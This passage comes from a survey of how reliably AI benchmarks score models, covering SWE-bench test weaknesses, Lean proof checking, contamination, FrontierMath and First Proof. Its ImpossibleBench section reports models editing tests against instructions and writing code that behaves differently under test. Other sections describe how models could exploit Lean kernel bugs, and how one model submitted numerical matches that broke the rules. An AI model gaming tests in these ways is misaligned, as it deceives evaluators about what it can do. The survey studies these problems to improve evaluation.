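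Even the strengthened tests probably miss some wrong fixes. An earlier project, UTBoost, also added tests to SWE-bench Verified but rejected only 105 of the same 11,041 fixes, less than 1%. The measured error rate rose about twentyfold when researchers searched harder, and a third attempt might find more wrong fixes.

Harder tasks don't necessarily come with better tests. Yu and colleagues applied their method to 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where the top system's score was only 45.9%. Scores on these tasks fell by 16.5 points on average, compared with 14.6 points on SWE-bench Verified. The comparison slightly overstates the drop on SWE-bench Pro, because the researchers sampled only tasks that at least one system had passed, and scores can't fall on the others.

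Yu and colleagues also found that the top system dropped to fifth place under better tests. Dong, Zhan and Hu reanalysed the data and were more cautious about whether such changes reveal the true ranking. Across the 30 systems, the new tests rejected between 10.8% and 23.2% of passes, while neighbours in the ranking are typically only 0.2 to 0.4 points apart. Correcting the verdicts reversed the order of 8 of 18 neighbouring pairs, but deleting the same share of passes at random reversed about as many. Better tests did help to identify the leaders. With them, only five systems were indistinguishable from the top one, down from 23.

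Weak tests let honest mistakes through, but a model can also exploit tests deliberately. ImpossibleBench measures this by turning ordinary programming tasks into ones with no legitimate solution. One version changes a single expected result so that it contradicts the instructions, and the other adds a check that contradicts an existing one. The researchers told the models to follow the instructions, and to stop and explain if the tests were wrong. The ideal score is therefore zero, and in the formula p is zero and every pass is false.

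On the tasks from SWE-bench, GPT-5 passed 76% of those with a changed result and 54% of those with contradictory tests. Claude Opus 4.1 and o3 passed about half of the tasks with contradictory tests. On short problems with a changed result, GPT-5 passed only 2.9%. Some models edited the tests despite being told not to, and others wrote code that behaved differently when it was being tested.

A pass is more conclusive when two checks contradict each other, because no program that behaves consistently can satisfy both. If only one expected result is changed, the new result could happen to fit a reasonable reading of a vague bug report. Zhong and colleagues removed tasks that the original fix could still pass, but a different legitimate fix might pass some of the remaining tasks.

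How often models cheated depended heavily on the harness. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated illegitimate passes but also lowered scores on the original, solvable tasks. Letting models read the tests but not edit them restored those scores but prevented only some of the cheating. Giving models a way to hand the task back to a person cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so their rates are weak evidence about current models.

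Hiding the tests therefore defends well against deliberate exploitation, but it doesn't make them more thorough. The original SWE-bench Verified tests are normally hidden from the model, yet the strengthened tests rejected a fifth of the fixes that had passed the original ones.

### Checking the solution directly

For some problems, such as 3SAT, a verifier can check a submitted solution against every condition it has to meet. Values chosen without reference to an 80-clause formula satisfy it with probability (7/8)⁸⁰, or about 2 in 100,000, compared with 1 in 4 for a guess on a four-option multiple-choice question. If the values do satisfy the formula, they are a correct solution, so accepting them is not an error.

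The next table applies the rates given so far to a model that truly solves 3% of a test and to one that truly solves half. The first and last rows count lucky guesses as false passes.

| Scoring method | Failures that pass (f) | False share of passes if the model solves 3% | False share of passes if the model solves 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, four options | 25% | 89% | 20% |
| AI judge, cheating on short programs | 11–14% | 78–82% | 10–12% |
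| AI judge, cheating in large projects | 35–58% | 92–95% | 26–37% |
| Original SWE-bench Verified tests, top system | 44% | 93% | 31% |
| Direct check of an 80-clause formula, unrelated guess | 0.002% | 0.07% | 0.002% |

The rows don't compare the methods fairly, because the judges were given deliberate cheating to detect, while the software tests checked plausible mistakes by a strong system. A model that can solve only 3% of SWE-bench Verified would probably write worse fixes, and the tests would catch more of them. But the gap between the last row and the others is far too large for these differences to explain.

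Direct checking works only if a program can examine the answer. A program can confirm that a proposed solution to a formula works, but if a model answers that the formula has no solution, there is nothing to check. The scorer then needs a stored answer, and models can again earn credit by guessing, as they could in MathConstraint. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) require a formal proof in *FrontierMath Erdős* because, they note, most open problems in mathematics ask for a proof of a general statement, which no single example can settle.

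### Formal proof and what it requires

Lean, which RePro used to check its rewritten problems, is the programming language that AI benchmarks use most for formal proofs. The user states a theorem and writes a proof, often with the help of small programs called tactics that fill in routine steps. A small core program called the kernel then checks every step against fixed logical rules, so it should reject an invalid proof even if a faulty tactic produced it.

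This is enough for a mathematician checking their own work. Lean's reference manual distinguishes such honest attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are meant to mislead. Benchmark owners have to plan for a model that proves an easier theorem with a similar name, changes a definition so that the theorem becomes trivial, assumes the result as an axiom, or interferes with the checking.

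Lean's *Comparator* is a checker built for this purpose. The owner supplies a challenge file, which contains the statement and a placeholder where the proof should go. The model supplies a solution file. Comparator then does the following:

1. It compiles both files in a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what the code can change, and exports the results.
2. It checks that the theorem in the solution, and every definition it depends on, is identical to the owner's version.
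3. It checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms, normally the three standard ones in Lean.
4. It replays the whole solution through the kernel from the beginning, and doesn't rely on any earlier check. The owner can also have it run a second kernel, nanoda, which other programmers wrote independently.

Comparator checks that the statement proved matches the statement in the challenge exactly. *Imaginary quadratic fields of class number at most 2000* (2026), a number theory paper, describes a test in which Comparator rejected an otherwise valid proof after the researchers changed a constant in the challenge from 0.0005811 to 0.0005812.

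A pass is conclusive only if several other things are in order:

- The challenge file and the library files it uses are trustworthy.
- Nobody has already compiled the solution, or any other hostile file, in the same workspace, where it could have altered the challenge.
- The sandbox, the operating system and the hardware work correctly.
- Comparator itself has no relevant bug.
- The kernel is correct or, if the owner uses two, at least one of them is.

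These conditions are easy to miss. The number theorists reused files they had compiled earlier, outside the sandbox. That makes no difference if a proof was written in good faith, but it weakens Comparator's guarantee against a proof written to deceive.

The kernel proved less secure than its small size suggests. Lean's release notes of 22 July 2026 describe a bug that Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. A malicious program could use it to make the kernel accept any theorem, including a false one, but the exploit didn't work through Comparator. Six days later, Lean's next release notes described a bug, found by Ramana Kumar, that could be exploited through Comparator. The nanoda kernel didn't have this bug but had another, and Kumar showed that one false proof could exploit both. *Postmortem for Lean Kernel Soundness Bug 14576* adds that a repository containing a supposed solution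 to the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem, also passed a week-old version of nanoda.

Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after the report. The August release notes list another kernel bug that affected Comparator, and the September notes list three more kernel bugs, which AI systems helped find. A Lean presentation from June 2026 describes a public site where anyone can submit an independent kernel, because disagreements between kernels expose bugs. Additional kernels make a false proof harder to construct, but Kumar's example shows that two of them don't make it impossible.

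An honest mistake is very unlikely to trigger such a bug. Kumar's, for example, required a program that sent a specially constructed definition straight to the kernel, bypassing Lean's ordinary checks. But AI models can now help find kernel bugs, and a model under test could raise its score by exploiting one. The guarantee against false positives therefore assumes that the kernel has no exploitable bug. Unlike with other scoring methods, the benchmark's owner can keep every proof and replay it whenever someone repairs the kernel, and a false pass that relied on the bug would then fail.

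### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

Even a perfect kernel can't establish that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended, which was also RePro's weak point. If the person or program that translated the problem into Lean accidentally made it too easy, a model can pass with a valid proof of the easier problem.

*Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection of 7,559 Lean statements, 1,642 of them open conjectures, in which contributors have corrected 291 mistaken statements. In 140 of these, the translation misrepresented the original text, for instance by leaving out a condition. Another 103 came from overlooking how Lean defines something. For example, Lean's natural numbers include 0, and subtracting 3 from 2 in them gives 0. A further 23 left out conventions that specialists take for granted, and 16 came from errors in the source text.

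One of the mistakes was in a definition of polynomials with odd coefficients. The polynomial x² + x + 1 should qualify, because all three of its coefficients are 1. However, Lean also gives every polynomial a coefficient of 0 for each power above its highest, which here means x³ and up. Because 0 is even, no polynomial met the original definition. Any theorem about "every polynomial with odd coefficients" would therefore have been true simply because there were none.

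The maintainers audited 100 statements, mostly solved research problems and simple tests of definitions, and found at least 14 that didn't match their source. Seven were still valid problems of similar or greater difficulty, four were impossible to prove as written, and three were weaker than intended. The best model proved 68 statements in this set, so three weak ones make little difference to its score. But if three out of 100 open conjectures were trivially weak, a model that proved those and solved three of the others would score 6%, and half of its passes would be false.

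Experience with open conjectures fits this calculation. The maintainers regularly run AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving system, on the collection. When they inspect what it has proved or disproved, they mostly find mistaken statements. They now manually inspect any result on an open conjecture before accepting it.

The risk varies with the subject. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) tests models on 492 conjectures about sequences of whole numbers, which need only simple definitions. People reviewed all 44 conjectures that an earlier system had resolved and found no mistaken statements. Adamczewski didn't repeat the review for the 147 that Claude Opus 4.8 resolved, and expects some of the statements to be wrong. He did recheck that model's proofs with Comparator, which failed to confirm five that another strict checker, SafeVerify, had accepted. All five concerned conjectures with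 an unusual defect in their Lean statements.

Problems that ask for an answer as well as a proof give a model another way to pass without solving them. If the question is which numbers have a certain property, a model can answer "the numbers with that property" and easily prove it correct. Comparator's documentation warns that someone must check such answers separately. The benchmark's owner can avoid this by asking only for a proof or disproof. Adamczewski and Bloom include a question about how many colours are needed to colour the plane so that no two points at distance 1 have the same colour. Mathematicians know that the answer is 5, 6 or 7, so the benchmark has a separate conjecture for each number.

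Contributors to *Formal Conjectures* also write small test theorems for new definitions. A test requiring x + 1 to count as a polynomial with odd coefficients would have caught the mistake. Such tests can't show that a long statement captures its author's intention, so a person still has to read it. But reading a statement of a few lines is much less work than refereeing a proof, and the owner can do it before any model attempts the benchmark.

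### The price of strict scoring

Strict scorers also reject correct work. Dong, Ma and colleagues examined 150 attempts by AI agents to complete tasks in web browsers and desktop programs. The attempts came from five benchmarks, and all had been officially marked as failures. In 16 of them (10.7%), the agent had completed the task. Another seven failed because the task itself was broken, for example because a search engine blocked the agent. In total, 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong. Because the sample contained only official failures, it can't be used to estimate the rate of false positives.

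The errors depended on the scoring method. WebArena, which often compares an answer with expected text, wrongly rejected 5 of 23 attempts. In one of them, the agent had correctly listed the five posts that the question asked for. WorkArena checks records in a business database, and the researchers found no wrong verdicts in its 24 attempts, though that is too few to rule out an error rate of 10%. Checking the outcome directly may therefore make a scorer less likely to accept wrong answers or reject correct ones, if it allows for every acceptable outcome.

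Requiring formal proof probably excludes much more correct work. Of the 2,923 statements in *Formal Conjectures* that mathematicians have settled, only 42% have a known formal proof. Perhaps nobody has tried to formalise some of the others, but translating a proof into Lean is often a substantial project. A model may have to prove standard results that are missing from Mathlib, Lean's main library, before it can begin its own argument. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that their benchmark may substantially underestimate mathematical ability for this reason. Some problems cannot be tested this way at all because Mathlib lacks the concepts needed to state them.

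The rules against cheating also exclude some legitimate proofs. Lean has a command that proves a statement by running compiled code, which is much faster than having the kernel do a long calculation. Comparator's usual settings forbid this command because it requires trusting the compiler as well as the kernel. A model with a correct proof that depends on a large computation must find a way to make the kernel check it.

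Computing limits can also cause a checker to reject correct proofs. SafeVerify had rejected two valid proofs in OEIS Open only because it ran out of resources, and Comparator accepted both. Adding these two and removing the five that Comparator didn't confirm changed the model's total from 147 to 144. *AXLE* (2026) describes a faster checker and compares it with Comparator on 1,000 submissions. The two agreed on all 938 that gave a conclusive comparison, but Comparator typically took about a minute and a half, and some proofs exceeded its ten-minute limit. A benchmark that counts a timeout as a failure will reject some correct proofs, while a longer limit only adds expense and checking time.

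Human referees can accept arguments that nobody has formalised. In the second round of First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on unpublished research problems, 30 experts reviewed 39 submissions, with two or three referees for each. They could ask for minor corrections to a flawed proof that the proof checker Lean would reject. But their judgements are partly subjective, and the organisers have to recruit referees again for every new system.

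How strict a scorer should be depends on how hard the test is. Suppose a lenient scorer accepts every right answer and 2% of wrong ones, while a strict scorer accepts no wrong answers but rejects 20% of right ones. If a model solves 50% of the items, the lenient scorer gives it 51% and the strict one 40%, so the lenient score is much more accurate. If the model solves 3%, the scores are 4.9% and 2.4%, and the strict score is closer.

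The strict scorer also keeps models' scores in proportion, as long as it rejects the same share of right answers from each. It is doubtful that formal proof meets this condition, because a model with more training in Lean will lose fewer of its correct arguments. Part of that model's lead may therefore reflect skill at formalisation rather than at mathematics.

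## Can anyone guarantee that test items were absent from training data?

A verifier that accepts only correct answers still accepts memorised ones. Searching the training data for leaks is unreliable, so benchmark owners who want to rule out memorisation instead use items created after training ended, which generators can produce, or items they believe no developer has seen. Each approach depends on an assumption, and some of these assumptions are much safer than others.

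### Items newer than the model

LiveCodeBench collects problems from programming contests and records when each one appeared, so evaluators can limit a test to problems newer than the model's training cutoff. EternalMath turns recently published theorems into problems whose answers a program can compute. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar benchmark, RealMath, which takes questions from mathematics and computer science papers posted after the tested models' cutoffs. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) lists two more, LemmaBench and arXivMath, whose creators also used recent papers because of the risk of contamination.

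Dates alone can guarantee that a test item was absent from training data when the model is open-weight, meaning that its developer has published the numbers that make it up. Anyone can download such a model, and the downloaded copy never changes, so it can't have learned from an item that someone wrote later. This guarantee doesn't require trusting the developer.

For other models, evaluators usually rely on the training cutoff that the developer states, and some developers don't state one. A stated cutoff may cover only the first and largest stage of training, while later stages use newer material. The release date is a safer limit, although a developer that runs the model on its own servers can update it without changing its name. Evaluators also have to wait for enough items newer than the release, so the scores arrive after people have started choosing between models.

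The item's own date can mislead too. A theorem published in a journal this year has often been online as a preprint for a year or more, so a benchmark that uses the journal's date may include results already in the model's training data. New contest problems and code repositories can also contain older material, so a recent date shows only that this version of the item is new.

Benchmarks that update gradually always contain some older items. LiveBench, by White and colleagues, replaces about a sixth of its questions with each update. Suppose a benchmark does this every month and discards the oldest items first. Just after an update, it has six equal batches, aged zero to five months. If a model's training data ended two and a half months ago, three batches are older than that, so half of the test could have leaked. The evaluator can leave those batches out, but this halves the number of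 items. A fair comparison of two models can use only the items newer than both training cutoffs, which may be very few.

The owner has to retest older models on each new edition before comparing scores, as with new draws from a generator. Each edition's items stay out of training data only until developers train their next models, unless the owner keeps the edition private.

### Private test sets

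A private test set can stay in use longer, but outsiders have to trust its owner. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues reduce this problem by separating a benchmark's content from its design. The content is the questions, answer key and scoring rules. The design is the account of what the benchmark measures and the evidence that it does so.

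They map several tests on these two dimensions. Stanford publishes both the content and the design of its HELM benchmark, so anyone can check it, but developers can also train on it. The company Scale AI keeps SEAL's questions private and describes its tasks only in broad terms. Truong and colleagues recommend private content with a public design, citing the SAT, the American university admissions test, as a model. Its owner keeps the current questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades.

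Truong and colleagues draw on economic models to argue for private content. In these models, one party sets a test and another decides how to prepare for it. A developer that doesn't know which items will appear gains less from preparing for particular ones. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on the models' assumptions, and that openness can be better when knowing the test leads people to improve rather than to game it.

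A public design doesn't show that the owner is impartial. Some organisations that run private benchmarks also sell access or consulting to the companies they rank, and might shape the test to suit their clients. Outsiders who can't see the items would find this hard to detect.

Testing a model can also expose the items more than giving the SAT to students does. Students forget most of what they read, but a company that runs a model on its own servers receives every item in full and can store it. NIST avoids this in its tests of face recognition software by never giving the companies the test images. An evaluator can do the same with an open-weight model by running it on a private computer. Most of the strongest language models, which attract the most interest, are available only through their developers' servers, so they are the hardest to test without revealing the items.

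Abouzaid and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested questions for First Proof on commercial models. They turned off the setting that lets companies train on users' chats, but Google still kept the chats for 3 days and OpenAI for 30. The researchers read Google's terms as allowing it to keep chats for up to 3 years if human reviewers had looked at them.

Some services offer zero data retention, a promise to store nothing. First Proof used this in its next round, but it wasn't available for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, so the organisers left that model out of their preliminary tests. Outsiders can't check whether a company keeps the promise.

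A stored prompt normally contains the question but not the answer. This gives limited protection because the developer could have experts or a stronger model solve the question and then train on the solution.

### FrontierMath

FrontierMath Tiers 1–4 is a mathematics benchmark in which all but 12 problems are private. It has had trouble with access and with errors. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, launched it in November 2024 with 300 problems in Tiers 1–3 and added 50 harder ones as Tier 4 in July 2025. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days. The model submits its answer as a short Python function, which a program can check.

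OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath's original 300 problems and owns them. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI had the problems and their solutions, except for a planned set of 50 whose solutions Epoch AI would withhold. Epoch AI was still finalising that set at the time of publication. Epoch AI had needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the funding, and received it only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about the arrangement.

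In an online discussion, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI said it had a "verbal agreement" that OpenAI would not train on the problems. One commenter replied that Epoch AI should get the agreement in writing. A written agreement would be easier to enforce, but outsiders still could not see whether OpenAI was following it.

The material withheld from OpenAI allows a partial check. By the time Epoch AI tested GPT-5.4, OpenAI had all 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to 237 of them. It also had 28 of the 48 private problems in Tier 4, with solutions. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compares GPT-5.4 Pro's scores on the problems OpenAI had with solutions and on the others.

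| Part of the benchmark | OpenAI had the solutions | Epoch AI withheld the solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |
| Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |

Neither difference is statistically significant. With only 53 withheld solutions in Tiers 1–3, chance could produce a gap of about 15 points in either direction, so the check could miss a moderate advantage. In Tier 4, the model did better on the problems that OpenAI had not been given. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports a similar earlier result, in which five of the eight problems GPT-5 Pro solved were among the 20 withheld ones. The scores therefore provide no clear evidence that OpenAI's access helped its models.

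The check also becomes less reliable with use. Whenever Epoch AI tests an OpenAI model on the withheld Tier 4 problems, the questions pass through OpenAI's servers.

The benchmark also contained many errors. OpenAI found more of them than expected while testing its models, according to a Chinese news report, *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026). Epoch AI then had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 flag suspicious problems, and mathematicians checked each one. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a new version that corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original set, which left 338.

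Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as "small but critical". If every error had caused the scorer to reject the right answer, a perfect model would have scored only 58% on the old version. The correction raised all the models' scores but changed their ranking very little.

The errors may have misled Epoch AI. In October 2025, it estimated that models of the time could solve less than 70% of FrontierMath. As a check, it picked ten unsolved problems at random and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each, all of which failed. Epoch AI took this as evidence about what GPT-5 could do. But some of the ten problems may have had wrong answer keys, in which case correct answers would have been marked wrong on every attempt.

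Outsiders could have checked only the 12 public problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records faults in two Tier 4 problems in January 2026, but the full extent of the errors emerged only about 18 months after the launch. *Formal Conjectures* also had many mistakes, but its contributors could find and correct them because it is public.

OpenAI had most of the solutions, so unlike its competitors, it could compare them with its models' answers and see where the answer key might be wrong. A benchmark's owner can reduce this imbalance by hiring independent experts to audit the items in confidence, or by publishing items once they are no longer in use.

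Secrecy didn't keep the benchmark hard, and the survey by Akhtar and colleagues found that it made no measurable difference to saturation. The best score on Tier 4 was about 5% at its launch. In September 2026, henry reports, GPT-6 Astra solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared Tier 4 saturated, although no single run had solved every problem. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, or 40 of the 41 private problems.

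Jay Pantone, who wrote the last problem, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, while GPT-6 Astra's solution was quite close to his own. OpenAI's access to the problems can't be the main reason scores rose so much, because Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 90.2% without that access.

### First Proof

Mathematicians often prove small results months before they publish them. First Proof uses these results as test items while the proofs are still private, then publishes everything, including the solutions. Outsiders can then check the problems for errors, but the organisers need new problems for every round.

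In the first round, in February 2026, 11 mathematicians published ten questions from their own research, each of which had a proof of about five pages or less. They posted the answers in encrypted form and released readable versions about a week later. The encryption kept the answers from developers during that week, but anyone could work on the questions. According to the Harvard Mathematics Department, AI systems collectively solved at least six, but it was sometimes hard to tell how much people had helped them, and some of the solutions were almost impossible to check.

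The organisers took much more control in the second round, described in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026). Contributors agreed not to work for AI companies during the project, and not to discuss their problems with any AI system except under zero data retention. The organisers ran all four systems themselves, with a limit of 24 hours and no human help. They accepted only publicly available models and harnesses built on them, so no company could enter an internal model.

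The referees didn't know which system had written a solution. Solutions that needed only minor revisions counted as passes. To separate minor from major revisions, the organisers asked referees whether they would trust a competent mathematician to fix the error without anyone reviewing the correction. Howlett (2026) notes in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* that some solutions were close to this line, so the best system scored six or seven out of ten, depending on how they were judged.

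Nature called this the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians. The claim about training data holds only if the contributors kept their results private and nobody else had published an equivalent result. Experts can easily be wrong about the second condition. During preliminary tests, the organisers dropped one problem because a model immediately reduced it to a known result, and another because a model found a paper from which the answer quickly followed.

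A new problem can also be built around an old idea. Richard Schwartz contributed a variant of his own published theorem about Möbius bands, the loops made by joining the ends of a strip of paper after a half twist. He changed the setting so that a model couldn't just quote the theorem and would have to adapt his proof or find its own. Abouzaid and colleagues report that three of the four systems solved the problem, all by adapting his proof. Several solutions copied his terminology and labels without citing him.

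The harnesses could fetch papers online, so the systems may have found the proof during the test instead of remembering it. Either way, they showed they could recognise a relevant proof and apply it in a new setting. That is useful in research, but much weaker evidence of original reasoning than a new proof would be. Another problem, on random processes, provided better evidence, because one system solved it with a new approach that impressed the referees.

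The third round took place in October 2026, with new problems and five systems.

| Round | Who ran the systems | Grading | Problems solved by at least one system | Best single system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Participants | Informal discussion | At least 6 of 10 | No official score |
| June 2026 | Organisers | 30 experts | 7 of 10 | 6 or 7 of 10 |
| October 2026 | Organisers | 30 experts, with negative scores for errors | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

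First Proof (2026) reports that the best system, ProofCouncil, solved 9 of 10 problems. ProofCouncil is an academic team's harness that makes many calls to AI models. Its core model, GPT-6 Astra, solved 7 by itself. ProofCouncil's run cost $1,888 and GPT-6 Astra's cost $36. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) lists the other scores: 4 for MerLean, 3 for Siege, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, and 0 for Humanize, which uses an open-weight model.

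Referees scored each solution from −1 to 1, and a system that submitted nothing received 0. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, submitting raises the expected score only when the answer is more likely right than wrong. Siege declined to answer five problems. A system that submits nothing when unsure saves mathematicians from checking bad proofs, a benefit that a count of correct answers doesn't measure.

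ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than in June. This is weak evidence of improvement by itself, because the October problems were different and could have longer solutions. With only ten problems per round, a difference of two could easily be chance. The gap between 9 and 0 in the same round is far too large to be chance.

Larger rounds would separate systems better, but suitable problems are scarce. Abouzaid and colleagues estimate that a typical mathematician might come up with and solve only a few such problems a year. Each round uses up ten problems and takes 30 experts two days to grade.

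First Proof's guarantee is still stronger than FrontierMath's in an important respect. Anthropic and OpenAI have donated to the project, but neither owns the problems or receives the solutions in advance. Contributors also have to keep their proofs secret for only a few months.

### Canary strings, encryption and unlearnable data

Some technical measures are meant to keep a test out of training data after its owner puts it online. The oldest and simplest is the canary string, a unique marker that developers can use to filter out a test file. It is easy to add, but it protects only the file that contains it. If someone copies a question into a forum post or translates it, the new version usually lacks the marker.

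A canary string can also reveal a leak. If a model reproduces this long random marker without being shown it, the model has almost certainly trained on a document that contained it. That document might be the test itself, or only a web page about canary strings.

Encryption works even if developers don't cooperate. A program that collects web pages for training will gather only meaningless characters, as long as nobody publishes the key. First Proof demonstrated this on a small scale by encrypting the answers to its first round. Encrypting the questions protects them less, because the evaluator has to decrypt them before an ordinary model can read them. If the model runs on its developer's servers, the evaluator has to send the questions there in readable form.

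Another cryptographic method, the zero-knowledge proof, addresses the lack of trust in private tests. It allows someone to prove a statement about hidden data without revealing the data. P4Bench applies such proofs to benchmarks. In general, a private test could use them as follows:

1. Before testing anything, the owner publishes a digital fingerprint of the items and answers. Any later change to them would produce a different fingerprint.
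2. The owner tests the model and publishes its score.
3. The owner also publishes a proof that the score follows from the model's answers and the fingerprinted key. Anyone can check this proof without seeing either.

This would stop an owner from quietly changing the answer key to favour a client. It wouldn't show that the key is correct, so a proof of this kind would have certified scores based on FrontierMath's wrong answers. It also wouldn't show that the items were absent from the training data. A developer could in principle prove their absence, but the proof would have to detect paraphrases and cover the entire training run, which is a vastly larger calculation than marking a test.

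The most ambitious idea is to publish items that a model can answer but can't learn from. Al-Lawati and colleagues argue that the Transformer, the design behind most language models, might make this possible because it processes data differently in training and in use. In ordinary training, a model learns to predict each next piece of a text, so the developer needs the text itself. To answer a question, the model needs only the numbers its software converts the text into. A benchmark's owner might therefore publish a question as numbers and keep the wording private.

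This is still a proposal, and Al-Lawati and colleagues call on other researchers to develop the methods. Different models convert text into different numbers, so the items would also need a form that works across models. However, if a model can answer an encoded question, a developer may be able to have it restate the question in plain words, then train on the restated version. The encoding would have to prevent this without making the question unanswerable.

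### Answers found during the test

Even if test items were absent from the training data, a model with web access may find the answers online during the test. First Proof published its third set of solutions on 14 October 2026. A model trained before then can't have memorised them, but any model with web access can now look them up. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* kept its system offline when testing it on these problems. It also removed the contributors' descriptions of their proofs from the problem pages, because these gave away the intended answers.

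Looking answers up can raise a score considerably, as it did for GPT-5 on the fixed mathematics tests in the BeyondBench experiments. If the answers aren't online, web access may be reasonable. Epoch AI allows it on FrontierMath because the problems are private and mathematicians also look up papers. But a paper can contain most of a solution even if its author never saw the problem. Epoch AI describes a model that found a 2011 preprint and used it to take a shortcut. First Proof also allows web access, and three of the five systems in its third round used search. Abouzaid and colleagues wanted conditions close to real research but acknowledge that problem-solving ability is hard to separate from search ability.

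Blocking particular websites is unreliable because copies of an answer may be elsewhere. Reviewing a model's search logs can reveal that it found the answer, but someone has to read them and decide what counts as legitimate research. Disconnecting the model from the internet is more reliable, but it removes a tool that most users would let it have. Epoch AI compromises in its benchmark of unsolved Erdős problems by cutting off the internet and providing an offline collection of papers. Every model then has the same library, and Epoch AI can check what is in it.

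A model with web access can also expose a private test by typing part of a problem into a search engine, which reveals that part to another company besides the model's developer.

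## Do unsolved problems meet all the criteria at once?

A benchmark made of unsolved problems doesn't need to be kept secret. If nobody knows the answer, no training data contains it, so a model that gives a correct answer can't be recalling it. People also want the answer for its own sake, so success is unusually good evidence of a useful ability. Wang and colleagues make this argument for HorizonMath, and Adamczewski and Bloom make it for FrontierMath Erdős.

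If the argument holds, unsolved problems meet two of the five criteria, absence from training data and relevance to a real ability, without anyone having to trust the benchmark's owner. Many are also so hard that saturation seems remote. But they are difficult to score because there is no answer key.

### Scoring without an answer key

HorizonMath uses only problems with a generator-verifier gap, which means that solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Ten of its 113 problems have known solutions and serve for calibration. The other 103 are unsolved and come in three types:

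- Exact formulas. The model receives the definition of a number, often as an integral, and must find an exact formula for it. The verifier compares the formula's value with a reference value to as many as 20 digits.
- New records. The model must improve on the best published solution, for example by arranging thin triangles so that together they cover a smaller area. The verifier measures the result.
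- New objects. The model must construct something that nobody has found. One problem asks for three 10-by-10 grids in which every digit appears once in each row and column. Laying any two of the grids over each other must produce all 100 possible pairs of digits.

The verifier can check everything that matters about records and objects, but a numerical match is only evidence that a formula is correct, because different numbers can agree to many digits. For example, e^(π√163) differs from the whole number 262,537,412,640,768,744 by less than a trillionth, so the two are identical when rounded to 20 digits.

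An unrelated formula has roughly a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of matching a given value to 20 digits, so a model that tries a thousand formulas is very unlikely to succeed by luck. An accidental match is much more likely if the model adjusts constants until the formula fits. Four five-digit constants allow nearly 10²⁰ combinations, and one of them may well match. HorizonMath's prompts discourage this by showing at most five significant figures, but a model that can run code can often compute more digits from the value's definition.

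For one integral from a physics calculation, GPT-5.4 Pro's formula matched the reference value to 140 digits. Wang and colleagues give a short derivation showing that the two are exactly equal.

A model can also match the digits without finding a formula. The reference value usually comes from numerical integration, so a model could submit a program that does the same integration. The program would match every digit, but mathematicians would learn nothing new from it. The rules therefore forbid numerical integration, infinite series and similar methods, and a language model checks each submission for them.

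This filter lowered the score of GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, from 53% to 8.8%. The model submitted 10 solutions that passed both checks and 50 that matched numerically but broke the rules. If the filter missed just 5% of forbidden solutions, two or three of those ten passes would be false. Wang and colleagues concede that the filter may accept subtle loopholes and reject unusual but valid answers. For exact formulas, HorizonMath's protection against false positives therefore depends partly on an AI judge.

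Eight of the nine model configurations scored below 10%. The best, GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, solved 13 of the 113 problems (11.5%). Seven of the 13 were calibration problems, whose solutions could be in its training data. The other six were new results, three of which GPT-5.4 Pro had also produced. Experts verified all six, of which four are exact formulas and two are new records. The non-GPT models solved only calibration problems.

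One of the records is for the thin triangles, 128 of which Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve had arranged to cover an area of 0.1148. GPT-5.4 Pro reduced this to 0.1091 by writing a program that repeatedly adjusts the triangles' positions and keeps any change that reduces the area. The record is genuine, but Wang and colleagues meant to exclude problems that numerical optimisation can solve. A problem can be unsolved only because nobody has run the right search for long enough.

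FrontierMath: Open Problems takes a similar approach with problems from working mathematicians. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* introduced it as a pilot set of problems that professionals had tried and failed to solve, and it has since grown to 50 problems. Each problem has a verifier written for it, though some verifiers provide strong numerical evidence rather than proof. The verifiers are private, so outsiders have to pay Epoch AI to check a solution.

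Writing a verifier for an unknown answer is error-prone. In July 2026, Epoch AI withdrew two problems because their verifiers wouldn't reliably recognise a correct solution. It also estimates that 10–40% of the problems can't be solved in the required form. If no suitable object exists, a model can't pass. With 50 problems, that would be 5 to 20, so a perfect mathematician might score only 60%, and nobody would know that this was the maximum. HorizonMath has the same weakness, since the three grids may not exist.

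### Accepting a proof or a disproof

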